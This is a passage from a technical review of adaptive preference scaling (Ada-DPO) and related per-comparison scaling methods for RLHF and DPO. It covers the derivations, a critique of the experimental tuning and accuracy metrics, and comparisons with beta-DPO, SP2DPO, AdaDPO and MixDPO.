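| 79% | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| 81% | 0.49 | 5 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 5 | 14.7 | 2.94 |

The switch comes just above 80%. At that point, two more annotators in a hundred multiply the reward difference by about 55, and no share of the votes leads to a difference between 0.14 and 6.9. A real reward model would partly smooth out this jump, because it cannot set the reward difference for each pair independently.

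Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that binary choices reveal only the ratio of the reward difference to the scale, because multiplying both by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A 95% preference fixes d/τ at 2.94, but the reward difference is 14.7 only because the developer set the upper bound on τ at 5.

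### Eliminating the scale

The best τ for a comparison can be worked out from its margin. Let x = m/τ. The derivative of −τ log σ(x) with respect to τ is −log σ(x) + x · σ(−x). Since log σ(−x) = log σ(x) − x, this is exactly the binary entropy of σ(x), so

dℓ/dτ = H(σ(m/τ)) + ρ.

A larger τ brings σ(m/τ) closer to one half and raises its entropy, so the derivative increases with τ and the loss has a single minimum. At ρ = −0.5, the derivative is zero where the entropy is 0.5. This happens when σ(m/τ) is about 0.8 or 0.2, or in other words when |m|/τ ≈ 1.39. The best scale is therefore

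τ = 0.72 · |m|,

unless this falls outside the bounds. It is 0.1 for margins smaller than about 0.14 in either direction, and 5 for margins larger than about 6.9.

Substituting the best τ back into the loss leaves a function of the margin m alone. Its slope is −σ(−m/τ), which is constant wherever τ is proportional to the margin. The slope is −0.2 for margins from 0.14 to 6.9, and −0.8 for margins from −6.9 to −0.14. The magnitudes 0.2 and 0.8 are the ends of the interval that the KL limit allowed for p, because the worst case puts as little weight as possible on a correct ranking and as much as possible on a wrong one.

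The next table compares the size of the slope, which is the comparison's influence on training, with that of ordinary cross-entropy.

| Margin | Best τ | Influence, adaptive loss | Influence, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 2.16 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
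| 10 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Cross-entropy almost stops widening a correct margin once it reaches 3, while the adaptive loss continues to widen it. Hong and colleagues contrast this with the hinge loss, which stops completely at a margin of 1. The adaptive loss widens small positive margins less strongly than cross-entropy does.

The two constant slopes also explain the switch at 80%. Suppose 79% of people prefer A and the reward difference is moderate. The upward push from votes for A is 0.79 × 0.2 = 0.158, and the downward push from votes for B is 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168, so the difference shrinks. At 81%, the upward push is 0.162 and the downward push is 0.152, so the difference grows until it passes 6.9 and the slopes begin to change.

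Both bounds are necessary for this shape. Without the upper bound, the slope would stay at −0.2 no matter how large the margin became, and the loss would have no minimum. Without the lower bound, the loss would have a sharp corner at zero, and the reward difference for a contested pair would be exactly zero.

### A fixed change to the loss

The method is therefore a fixed change in the shape of the loss. Two comparisons with the same margin get the same τ, even if one concerns taste and the other an obvious factual error. The scales add no information about the annotator or the pair beyond what is already in the margin, although Hong and colleagues describe them as specific to each comparison and learned during training.

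The training algorithm confirms this, because it doesn't store the scales between steps. For each comparison that it samples, it

1. sets τ to 1;
2. improves τ by a few steps of Newton's method, moving it back to the nearest bound if it leaves the permitted range;
3. holds τ fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the reward model.

Newton's method divides the first derivative by the second, and subtracts the result from τ:

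new τ = τ − [H(σ(x)) + ρ] / [x² · σ(x) · σ(−x) / τ], with x = m/τ.

For a margin of 3, three steps take τ from 1 to 1.76, 2.09 and then 2.16, which is correct to two decimal places. Hong and colleagues used three steps for robots and five for language models, which added almost no computation. A developer could also skip these steps by calculating the ratio 1.39 once before training and dividing every margin by it.

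The paper states that the loss is strictly convex in τ, which guarantees that Newton's method has only one solution to find. This is true except when the margin is zero, because the second derivative is then zero and Newton's update divides by it. DPO normally starts at this point, since the policy and the reference model are identical. The correct scale there is the lower bound, so an implementation only needs to avoid dividing by zero.

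Under adaptive preference scaling, a comparison's influence on training never increases with the margin, but it falls more slowly than under cross-entropy as the margin grows. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as giving larger weights to strong preferences and smaller weights to ambiguous ones, which is true of τ but not of influence. In the batch of four comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, switching from cross-entropy to adaptive scaling raises the easiest comparison's share of the influence from 7% to 14% and the hardest one's from 56% to 57%.

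Since τ depends on the margin, the method can treat a preference as strong only if the model already gives it a large margin. Kaufmann and colleagues note that without a separate signal of preference strength, ordinary RLHF relies entirely on the model's ability to generalise from one comparison to another. The same is true of this method. If the model could fit each pair independently, with only one label per pair, every margin would keep growing and every τ would reach the upper bound. Hong and colleagues found that τ rises with preference strength, but this will happen whenever the margin also rises with preference strength.

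An alternative is to use outside information. In 2023, Ziang Song and colleagues proposed different losses for open-ended questions, where ambiguity is desirable, and closed questions, which need a definite answer. Hong and colleagues object that someone has to label each question's type, and that some questions are of both types. However, the labels provide information that cannot be learned from the margin.

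### The version for DPO

Ada-DPO, the version for direct preference optimisation, replaces the reward difference with the policy's log-ratio difference. If Δ is this difference before multiplication by β, the loss for one comparison is

−τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ.

Beta disappears because it can be absorbed into the scale τ. Replacing τ with βτ in the original loss makes β a constant factor of the whole expression and leaves ρ unchanged. 1/τ then replaces β, so values of τ from 0.1 to 5 correspond to values of β from 10 to 0.2.

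Whether Ada-DPO requires larger policy changes than DPO therefore depends on DPO's β. For a 95% preference, Ada-DPO in the example requires a log-ratio difference of 14.7, half the 29.4 that DPO would require at the common default of β = 0.1. For a 60% preference, it requires 0.04, about a hundredth of DPO's 4.1. An upper bound of 10 would match DPO at β = 0.1 on clear preferences. The best settings Hong and colleagues found had upper bounds of 4 for summaries and 5 for dialogue, which correspond to β = 0.25 and β = 0.2.

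As Khorasani and colleagues note, the loss divides the log-ratio difference by the scale τ and then multiplies the logarithm by τ. The multiplication cancels the division's effect on the size of the gradient, so a larger τ raises the target without making the training steps smaller. Lowering β in DPO also raises the target, but it makes the steps smaller.

### The quadratic version

Hong and colleagues also propose a version that needs no upper bound. It replaces the part of the penalty that contains ρ₀ with a quadratic term:

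−τ log σ(m/τ) − τ log 2 + ρ₀τ².

If a share p of annotators prefers A, the best scale is now

τ = [log 2 − H(p)] / (2ρ₀),

or τ₀ if that is larger. At ρ₀ = 0.1 and τ₀ = 0.1, the scale is 0.10 for a 60% preference, 0.96 for 80% and 2.47 for 95%. It can never exceed log 2 / (2ρ₀), which is about 3.47. The corresponding reward differences are 0.04, 1.34 and 7.28.

The quadratic term removes the sudden switch, so the reward difference rises only from 1.19 to 1.50 between 79% and 81%. It also keeps the second derivative positive at a margin of zero, so Newton's method no longer divides by zero there.

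In the quadratic version, ρ₀ sets the strength of a penalty instead of a radius. Solving for τ first shows that the worst case is taken over all possible weights, with a penalty equal to the squared KL divergence divided by 4ρ₀, as long as τ is above its lower bound. This version is a smoother change to the loss than the first, but the best scale still depends only on the size of the margin, because the derivative with respect to τ is H(σ(m/τ)) − log 2 + 2ρ₀τ.

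### Robust mathematics with a different purpose

A comparison with the original robust method supports the view of Hong and colleagues that their aim, better reward learning, is orthogonal to distributional robustness. Qi and colleagues minimise

λ log[average of exp(ℓ_i / λ)] + (λ − λ₀) · ρ,

where ℓ_i is the loss on training example i, ρ is the radius and λ₀ is a small positive lower bound on the multiplier λ. A single λ applies to the whole dataset, and the average inside the logarithm links all the examples, so hard examples gain weight at the expense of easy ones. The weights have the same form as KLDPO's, but Qi and colleagues fix the radius and find the temperature during training.

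Adaptive scaling handles each comparison separately. Each one keeps an equal share of the average, and the worst case only moves weight between −m and zero within that comparison, so no choice of p represents a different mix of annotators, prompts or labels. The ambiguity set is centred on an even division of weight, whatever the data contain, whereas DRO normally centres it on the training distribution.

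The method can make a model more vulnerable to a shift in preferences between annotators and users. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A, but only 70% of users do. Ordinary training gives a reward difference of 2.20 and an average cross-entropy loss of 0.76 on the users. In the worked example, the adaptive loss gives a difference of 10.99 and an average loss of 3.30 on the users. The method does better than ordinary training when the annotators are more divided. If 79% of annotators and 60% of users prefer A, the average loss on the users is 0.68 with the adaptive reward and 0.77 with the ordinary one. These losses are calculated by interpreting both rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, as they would be once the scales are gone.

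Later papers disagree about how to classify the method. Sahu and Wells list it under "Robust DPO", together with Dr. DPO, WDPO and KLDPO. Kim and colleagues discuss it in a review of robust methods, but add that its focus is not distributional robustness. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* puts it in a category for data in which some preferences are clearer than others, and has separate categories for annotator heterogeneity, which includes group-robust DPO, and for label noise, which includes Dr. DPO. The survey's classification is the most useful of the three because it is based on what the method does rather than the mathematics behind it.

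### When annotators disagree

The adaptive loss can help with disagreement if the data contain several votes on each pair, or if the model can generalise from similar pairs. For the 70/30 split, it gives a reward difference of 0.085 instead of 0.85. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the policy then produces A 70% of the time. With a difference of 0.85, it would produce A about 4,800 times as often as B. The policy matches the vote exactly only because τ₀ and β are equal here, but any small τ₀ would keep it closer to the reference model on contested questions.

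When the minority is smaller, adaptive scaling instead enlarges the reward difference. If 15% of annotators prefer B, the difference in favour of A is 8.67, compared with 1.73 in ordinary training. At β = 0.1, the policy would very rarely give the minority's answer in either case, but the larger difference gives this question more weight when the policy must trade reward on one question for reward on another.

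The developer's choice of radius, ρ₀, determines how large a minority must be for a pair to be treated as contested. For language models, Hong and colleagues tried values between 0.05 and 0.5. The minority must exceed about 34% at 0.05, 28% at 0.1, 13% at 0.3 and 5% at 0.5. The 70/30 split is therefore treated as a clear preference at 0.05 and a contested one at 0.1. Small values, which protect only the largest minorities, often performed best in the paper's tests.

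The method also cannot distinguish between reasons for disagreement. A divided population and one with weak preferences produce the same votes, so they get the same scale. Label noise can also make a clear preference look contested. If 95% of people prefer A but a script swaps 20% of the labels at random, only 77% of the recorded votes favour A, and the reward difference in the example falls from 14.7 to 0.12. Khorasani and colleagues, who fit a scale to each prompt, warn that disagreement may come from an unclear task or from legitimate differences in preference, so they do not treat their scale as a measure of annotation noise. The same caution applies to τ.

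*Diverging Preferences* found that reward models often score contested pairs decisively, so with only one label per pair, the method may not detect the disagreement. If the model gives a contested pair a margin of 3 and the only recorded label favours the same response, the adaptive loss pushes the margin up about four times as strongly as cross-entropy does.

Hong's method also doesn't account for differences in how much people care. Imai and colleagues point out that it gives each comparison one definite sensitivity, whereas their own MixDPO uses a distribution of sensitivities across the population. Two annotators who choose opposite responses produce margins of m and −m, and the best τ is the same for both, even if one feels strongly about the answer and the other hardly minds.

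## What the experiments on adaptive preference scaling show

All published tests of adaptive preference scaling come from Hong and colleagues, who tried it on three simulated robots and two language tasks. It beat ordinary training in all their main comparisons, but the size and cause of the gain are less clear.

### Simulated robots

The robots were the two-legged HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, all from the PyBullet physics simulator. The simulator's true reward, rather than a human judge, decided every comparison, so the labels contained no mistakes or disagreement. In the main experiment, each comparison was between two single time steps, whereas Christiano and colleagues had shown people clips of a second or two.

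Training repeated three steps:

1. PPO improves the policy using the current reward model, and the policy produces new movements.
2. The true reward labels pairs of these movements, some of which are set aside for testing.
3. The reward model, a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trains on the remaining pairs.

Each run lasted 3 million time steps, and the team used ten random seeds. They measured the policy by its return, which is the total true reward it collects in an episode. They measured the reward model by its accuracy, the percentage of test pairs it ranked correctly. They chose the training settings once by the highest return and once by the highest accuracy.

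| Task | Settings chosen by | Return, cross-entropy | Return, adaptive | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Return | 2,724 | 2,875 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Ant | Return | 2,918 | 3,177 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Hopper | Return | 1,325 | 1,692 | 92.1 | 91.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Accuracy | 2,621 | 2,865 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| Ant | Accuracy | 2,751 | 3,009 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
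| Hopper | Accuracy | 745 | 1,135 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

With settings chosen by return, the adaptive loss raised returns by 6% on HalfCheetah, 9% on Ant and 28% on Hopper, while accuracy hardly changed. When each method's ten runs are sorted from worst to best, the adaptive loss is ahead at every rank on all three tasks. The gains fell to 4%, 5% and 16% when the team repeated the experiment with segments of 25 time steps. The quadratic version, tested only on Ant, reached a return of 3,117.

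Some of the adaptive loss's gain may come from more extensive tuning. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the team searched 12 combinations of learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the data) for cross-entropy. The adaptive loss has two further settings, the radius ρ₀ and the upper bound on τ, so its search covered 72 combinations. On Hopper, the team searched 3 combinations for cross-entropy and 18 for the adaptive loss. The paper does not mention any new runs to confirm the results of the best settings. If all settings were equally good and returns differed only by chance, the best of 72 would beat the best of 12 by about three-quarters of a standard error on average, and the best of 18 would beat the best of 3 by about one. The tables give no standard errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the larger search.

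The winning settings on Ant and Hopper also don't fit the usual explanation of why the method works. Hong and colleagues argue that it helps by letting reward differences grow larger where preferences are clear, but the best upper bound on τ for both tasks was 1, the fixed scale of cross-entropy. With this bound and the winning radius of 0.1, the adaptive loss has exactly the same slope as cross-entropy for all margins beyond 0.94 in either direction, and the two losses differ only for smaller margins. At a margin of 0.3, the adaptive loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.28, compared with 0.43 for cross-entropy. At −0.3, the strengths are 0.72 and 0.57.

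If the gains on Ant and Hopper are real, they must therefore start with how the loss treats pairs that the model ranks by a small margin, whether correctly or not. Hopper's 28% gain is the cleaner comparison because the best learning rate and number of epochs were the same for both methods there, but differed on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the best upper bound was 3, so the original explanation remains possible.

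### Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

On Hopper, training the cross-entropy reward model for three epochs instead of five raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons from 92.1% to 93.2%, but the return fell from 1,325 to 745. Choosing a reward model by its held-out accuracy can therefore lead to a much lower return. When preferences come from people, accuracy is still the obvious criterion, because nobody can compute the true return.

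Hong and colleagues report that this problem is smaller with the adaptive loss, so developers could tune the reward model before the policy. The next table shows how much return each method lost when the settings were chosen by accuracy instead of return.

| Task | Segment length | Return lost, cross-entropy | Return lost, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 104 | 10 |
| Ant | 1 | 167 | 168 |
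| Hopper | 1 | 580 | 557 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 11 | 81 |
| Ant | 25 | 94 | 43 |
| Hopper | 25 | 87 | 0 |

Choosing a policy by accuracy instead of by return clearly sacrificed less return with the adaptive loss than with cross-entropy in three cases, about the same in two and more in one. This is weak support for the idea that the adaptive loss aligns accuracy more closely with return. The results show a simpler advantage more clearly: in five of the six cases, the adaptive policy chosen by accuracy had a higher return than the cross-entropy policy chosen by return. They suggest that a developer could use the adaptive loss without seeing the true return and still do better than with a well-tuned cross-entropy loss.

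Even this comparison used information that a developer would lack. The figures are the highest returns each policy reached during training, and identifying them requires the true reward.

### Why accuracy and policy quality come apart

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while the policy also responds to their size. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and a reward model assigns them 0, 0.9 and 1. The model ranks every pair correctly. But suppose the policy must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble has a true expected reward of 5, against 1 for the certain outcome. Under the reward model, these values are 0.5 and 0.9, so the policy learns to choose the certain outcome.

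Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring this kind of error by the correlation, across pairs, between the sizes of the true and predicted reward differences, ignoring which response is ahead. For the three pairs in the example, the correlation is about −0.3, even though accuracy is 100%. Hong and colleagues knew the true rewards of their robots, so they could have calculated a similar correlation. They did plot learned reward differences against true ones on Ant, and found that the adaptive loss gave smaller differences than cross-entropy to close pairs and larger differences to clear ones. This supports the view that the method changes the relative sizes of rewards. Relative sizes matter here because the team's version of PPO rescales its estimates of how good each action was, which largely cancels any change that multiplies all rewards equally.

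Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors do not harm policy training and others help it. Versions of accuracy that account for this usually predicted the performance of trained language models better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Another problem is that the policy changes during training. In a small example with two-dimensional actions, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a reward model was accurate for the initial policy but soon became less accurate as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then fell. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting new labels throughout training.

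Their accuracy figures have other weaknesses, though. They average over only the first million of the 3 million time steps, and the test pairs in each run come from that run's own policy. One reward model can therefore score higher than another because its policy produces movements that are easier to rank. The figures are also inconsistent, since two tables list an Ant baseline with the same return of 2,917.81 but give its accuracy as 85.57% and 90.08%.

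The gap between accuracy and policy quality also appears in much larger models. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges with similar accuracy on three benchmarks by using each to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

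*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted how well it picks the best of several answers, but that for reinforcement learning it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. It also cites Razin and colleagues, who found that the spread of the scores a reward model gives to different answers also affects training. A loss that changes this spread could therefore improve a policy without improving the reward model's accuracy.

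### Summaries and dialogue

In the language experiments, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer questions from HH-RLHF. They then trained it on human preference comparisons with Ada-DPO, the adaptive version of DPO, and with three alternatives: DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, which uses a hinge loss.

An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training, on 800 prompts per task. An answer counted as a win only if the judge chose it in both orders of presentation, so a model no better than the original would win less than half the time. Hong and colleagues identified the judge as Claude 2 in their preprint and Claude 3 in the published version, but the win rates in the tables are identical.

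Ada-DPO had the highest win rate on both tasks, with accuracy similar to the alternatives. It also had a higher win rate than DPO when the team chose the settings by accuracy. The paper shows these results in bar charts and gives exact numbers only for the quadratic version on dialogue. That version raised the win rate from 53.4% to 56.0%, while accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.6%.

That improvement amounts to 21 more wins in 800 and could easily be due to chance. If the two win rates are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, nearly as large as the difference. That standard error also leaves out variation between training runs, because the team trained each language model with only one seed.

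Both accuracies are also close to the 50% that guessing would achieve. In the Dr. DPO tests, ordinary DPO reached 63.6% on the same dataset with a smaller model. Hong and colleagues chose these settings for their win rate, so higher accuracy may have been possible. Still, a model that barely predicts people's choices may be winning for reasons that have little to do with their preferences, such as a style the judge favours.

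Tuning again favoured the adaptive method. The team tried 64 combinations of settings for Ada-DPO and 16 for DPO on summaries, and 36 and 9 respectively on dialogue. They chose the best settings using the same win rates they reported, and they describe no separate set of test prompts.

Results also depended on the radius ρ₀, which Hong and colleagues call the most important of the new settings. On Ant, the choice seems to have mattered only moderately. Returns stayed at around 3,000 or above, compared with 2,918 for cross-entropy. On summaries, win rates appear from the plot to have varied by tens of percentage points. The quadratic version also needs a value for ρ₀. A developer who could not afford to have an AI model or people judge the outputs for several values would risk choosing a bad one.

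### Learned scales and stated confidence

The annotators who compared summaries rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 4, and Hong and colleagues found that the average τ rose with this rating. They take this as evidence that the method adapts to preference strength. The effect was small, as the averages all lie between roughly 3.0 and 3.6, while τ could vary from 0.1 to 4. For about 40% of comparisons, τ reached the upper bound.

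τ increases with the size of the margin. With the settings that worked best for summaries, it is about 1.06 times the log-ratio difference until it reaches the upper bound of 4. The correlation between τ and annotator confidence therefore shows that the model tended to separate two summaries more widely when the annotator was more confident.

The paper does not report whether margins from ordinary DPO rise with confidence just as much, so the correlation does not show that the adaptive loss was needed.

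Two examples from the paper show how Ada-DPO can separate clear preferences from doubtful ones when the margins reflect preference strength. In one pair, the rejected summary repeats one word over and over. In the other, the two summaries are nearly identical. With DPO, the reward difference for the first pair was about three times that for the second (1.13 against 0.385). With Ada-DPO, it was nearly 1,000 times as large (30.4 against 0.031). The examples are hand-picked, but they illustrate a clear and a doubtful preference well.

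The scales in the robot experiments cannot measure disagreement, because there was none. On Ant, about 60% of the scales reached the upper bound and 10% fell to the lower bound. The average τ rose with the true reward difference, as expected if two nearly equal movements are harder for the network to separate.

The stated strength of a preference is only a partial guide to whether people agree. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people rate how much better one response is than another. They set aside one annotator's rating and looked at pairs on which the others all preferred the same response. The remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. Strength ratings therefore give some information about agreement, but the test leaves out pairs on which the other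 annotators disagreed, which matter most here.

A better policy also would not prove that the scales measure preference strength. In another experiment, Khorasani and colleagues trained a network to predict how much annotators' ratings would vary, and used its predictions to set the scales. The predictions were almost unrelated to the actual variation (correlation 0.015), yet the resulting policy did better than DPO on 400 prompts.

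### No independent tests so far

No later study appears to have used the reward-model or DPO version of the method as a baseline. Khorasani and colleagues describe Ada-DPO and quote its dialogue result, but they did not include it among the nine existing methods they ran. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss the reward-model version as complementary to their own work but do not test it. *AdaDPO* (2026) presents a different method, which adjusts β using a ratio calculated during training, so its results are not evidence about Ada-DPO.

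Hong and colleagues did not report results for separate annotators or groups, so it is unknown whether the method helps or harms people with minority preferences. The summary and dialogue tasks could have shown how the method affects real disagreement, but they were scored by a single AI judge of overall quality, which cannot detect such an effect. The robot tasks are stronger evidence that the loss can improve a policy, since they used ten seeds and an objective measure of success, but their labels came from a single reward function and so never conflicted.

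## Other ways to scale each comparison, and the step-size problem

Ada-DPO sets each comparison's scale from that comparison's own margin. Other methods that replace DPO's single β set the scale from the average margin of a batch, a language model's assessment of the pair, the probabilities of the two responses, or a distribution of sensitivities across the population. Below, Δ is the log-ratio difference before multiplication by β, so the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ). In Ada-DPO, 1/τ replaces β, so a large scale τ corresponds to a small β.

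### The average margin of a batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), who also developed Dr. DPO, found in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on how clear the preferences are. They trained small Pythia models on two versions of HH-RLHF. One kept the original pairs, and the other replaced every rejected response with one written by a small fine-tuned model, which made the preferred response more clearly better. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered one model's win rate from about 42% to 33%. On the clearer pairs, a larger β helped.

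Their method therefore raises β for batches with large margins:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α · (M − M₀)].

M is the average margin in the batch, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, β₀ is the starting value (usually 0.1), and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6 and β₀ = 0.1, a batch whose average margin is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13.

This is the opposite of Ada-DPO, where a larger margin gives a larger τ and so a smaller β. Both papers report gains, so at least one of their explanations is incomplete. The artificial pairs may partly explain the disagreement. The same model wrote all the rejected responses in the clearer version, so a policy could widen its margins by learning to avoid that model's habits, and a larger β limits how far it does so.

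The method also drops a fifth of each batch. It is most likely to keep comparisons with margins near M₀, so it tends to remove both the easiest comparisons and those that the model contradicts most. Wu and colleagues regard the contradicted ones as possible labelling errors, but sincere minority votes would look the same.

On HH-RLHF, the largest Pythia model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 51.5% with DPO, 55.2% with the changing β, 53.4% with the filter and 57.1% with both. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 40.4% to 43.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral-7B, though Mistral's raw win rate fell from 21.6% to 20.4%.

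Applying the same formula to each comparison separately did worse than a fixed β. When 40% of the pairs came from the clearer version, the win rate was 34.9% with a β for each batch, 29.2% with ordinary DPO's fixed β and 16.8% with a β for each comparison. One cause could be that the formula sets no lower limit on β. With α = 0.6, a comparison whose margin is 2 below the average gets a negative β, which trains the model towards the rejected response. The experiment didn't test Ada-DPO, whose scale moves in the other direction and stays within fixed bounds.

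### A language model's opinion of the pair

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, get information that the margin lacks from three commercial language models. Each model rates how large the difference between the two responses is, and how confident it is that the difference is real and the label justified. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and they set β for the pair:

β = 0.03 + 0.27 · size · confidence.

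In the most thorough version, each model answers three differently worded prompts. The method takes the median of each model's three answers and then averages these medians across models. The models also label the main kind of difference, such as safety, factual accuracy or style, but the formula does not use this label.

He and colleagues want clear preferences to affect training more than doubtful ones. Suppose one pair gets 0.9 on both ratings, while another gets 0.3 for size and 0.5 for confidence. Their values of β are 0.25 and 0.07, so the clear pair starts with about 3.5 times the influence. But a smaller β also raises the Δ that training aims for. If 95% of people preferred the chosen response, Δ would have to reach 12 for the first pair and 42 for the second. Once Δ is above about 9 for both pairs, the doubtful one has more influence, so the method favours doubtful preferences later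 in training.

This is also why setting a separate β for each pair is not equivalent to weighting each pair, as He and colleagues prove. A weight multiplies a comparison's influence by the same factor at every margin, while β changes how quickly the influence falls as the margin grows.

They trained four models on about 60,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

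| Model | DPO, best of three values of β | Random β for each pair | SP²DPO, all ratings combined | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | – | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The combined ratings did slightly worse than tuned DPO on all three models the team tested them on. The best version beat tuned DPO on two of four models. However, the team picked that version from at least nine candidates by its score on the same benchmark, while picking DPO's β from only three values. A gain of 0.1 or 1.1 points could easily come from that selection.

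The combined ratings beat random values of β by 0.8 to 2.2 points, which is some evidence that the ratings are informative. However, the random values were spread evenly from 0.03 to 0.3, and the ratings probably produced a different average β. Shuffling the rated values among the pairs would be a better control, because it would keep their distribution and remove only their connection to the content.

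### The probabilities of the two responses

*AdaDPO*, which is unrelated to Ada-DPO, gives the preferred and rejected responses different values of β. The motivation is that the DPO loss changes faster with the rejected response's probability than with the preferred one's. If the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the loss changes five times as fast with the rejected response's probability. On this view, DPO mostly teaches a model to avoid bad answers.

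The method leaves the rejected response's β unchanged and multiplies the preferred response's β by

[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] / [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)],

treating this ratio as a constant when it calculates the gradient. The two slopes are then equal. For long responses the ratio can become enormous, so the experiments used average log-probabilities per token and capped the ratio at 2.

It is debatable whether DPO has a fault here, because it already pushes the two log-probabilities with equal force, as *AdaDPO* acknowledges. The correction pushes harder on the preferred response, and the AdaDPO margin is no longer a difference between two rewards, because the constant Z(x) cancels in DPO only because both responses have the same β. The ratio also does not measure how clear a preference is or whether people agree on it.

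The experiment, which used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, was more even-handed than most because it searched the same four learning rates and four values of β for both methods. AdaDPO had the higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of the 16 combinations. Its best result was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. The reported standard error of the raw win rates was 1.8 points.

The other two benchmarks showed no benefit. On Arena-Hard, DPO won 42.9% of comparisons (95% interval 41.1 to 44.6) and AdaDPO won 41.5% (39.7 to 43.1). On MT-Bench, AdaDPO scored 8.03 out of 10 and DPO 8.01, a difference *AdaDPO* treats as meaningless. Performance was also sensitive to the cap. Raising it from 2 to 2.5 lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 44.2% to 40.5%, a drop about twice the size of the method's best gain over DPO, although *AdaDPO* calls performance robust for caps between 1.5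 and 2.5.

### A distribution of sensitivities

MixDPO is the only one of these methods that tries to describe differences between annotators. Imai and colleagues borrow the mixed logit model, which economists use for choices by people who differ in their sensitivity to such things as price or travel time. They treat β as a random quantity with a distribution p(β), and the loss becomes

−log E[σ(βΔ)],

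where E is the average over β drawn from p. For each comparison, the model averages the probability of the recorded choice over more and less sensitive people, and then takes the logarithm. If p contains a single value, the loss is the same as in DPO. Training adjusts the distribution together with the policy, and it needs no group labels.

Imai and colleagues tried two families of distributions, both restricted to positive values. In the LogNormal version,

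β = exp(μ + s · z),

where z comes from a standard normal distribution and training adjusts μ and s. The average has no exact formula, so the algorithm estimates it from 16 random draws. This adds about 2% to training time.

The Gamma version has a shape k and a rate λ, and its mean is k/λ. For positive Δ the average is an infinite sum:

E[σ(βΔ)] = 1 − [λ/(λ + Δ)]^k + [λ/(λ + 2Δ)]^k − [λ/(λ + 3Δ)]^k + …

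For negative Δ, the average is one minus the value for |Δ|. The algorithm adds up 1,000 terms, and training takes about 10% longer than with DPO.

The distribution changes how far the policy must move to match a preference. In the experiments, the Gamma version started at k = 2 and λ = 16.7. With these values, if 60% of people prefer a response, the best Δ is about 3.5, compared with 4.1 for DPO at β = 0.1. For an 80% preference it is 14.5 instead of 13.9, and for a 95% preference 49 instead of 29. MixDPO therefore makes Δ larger than DPO does for clear preferences and slightly smaller for contested ones, as Ada-DPO does, but without a sudden switch.

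The Gamma version also reduces the influence of labels that conflict strongly with the model's ranking. In DPO at β = 0.1, the size of the loss's slope rises from 0.05 when Δ is 0 to 0.099 when Δ is −50. In the Gamma version, it falls from 0.06 to 0.029. An annotator with a very low β could have made almost any choice, so low sensitivity can explain a surprising label, and the model's ranking need not change. As with Dr. DPO, this helps if the label is a mistake but reduces the influence of annotators who sincerely hold a minority view.

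Imai and colleagues argue that a fixed β lets common but weak preferences outweigh rare but strong ones. Their MixDPO loss cannot directly correct this, because a single label doesn't show how strongly the annotator felt. It also averages over β separately for each comparison, so it does not link labels from the same person, even when the dataset identifies its annotators.

Because β is always positive, people in the model all rank the responses the same way and differ only in how consistently they choose the better one. The model can describe the lukewarm population in the 70/30 example but not the divided one, in which 30 people always prefer B. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in the strength of preferences, not their direction. Allowing β to be negative would not solve this, because every question would then have the same chance of a reversed ranking.

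### Results on three datasets

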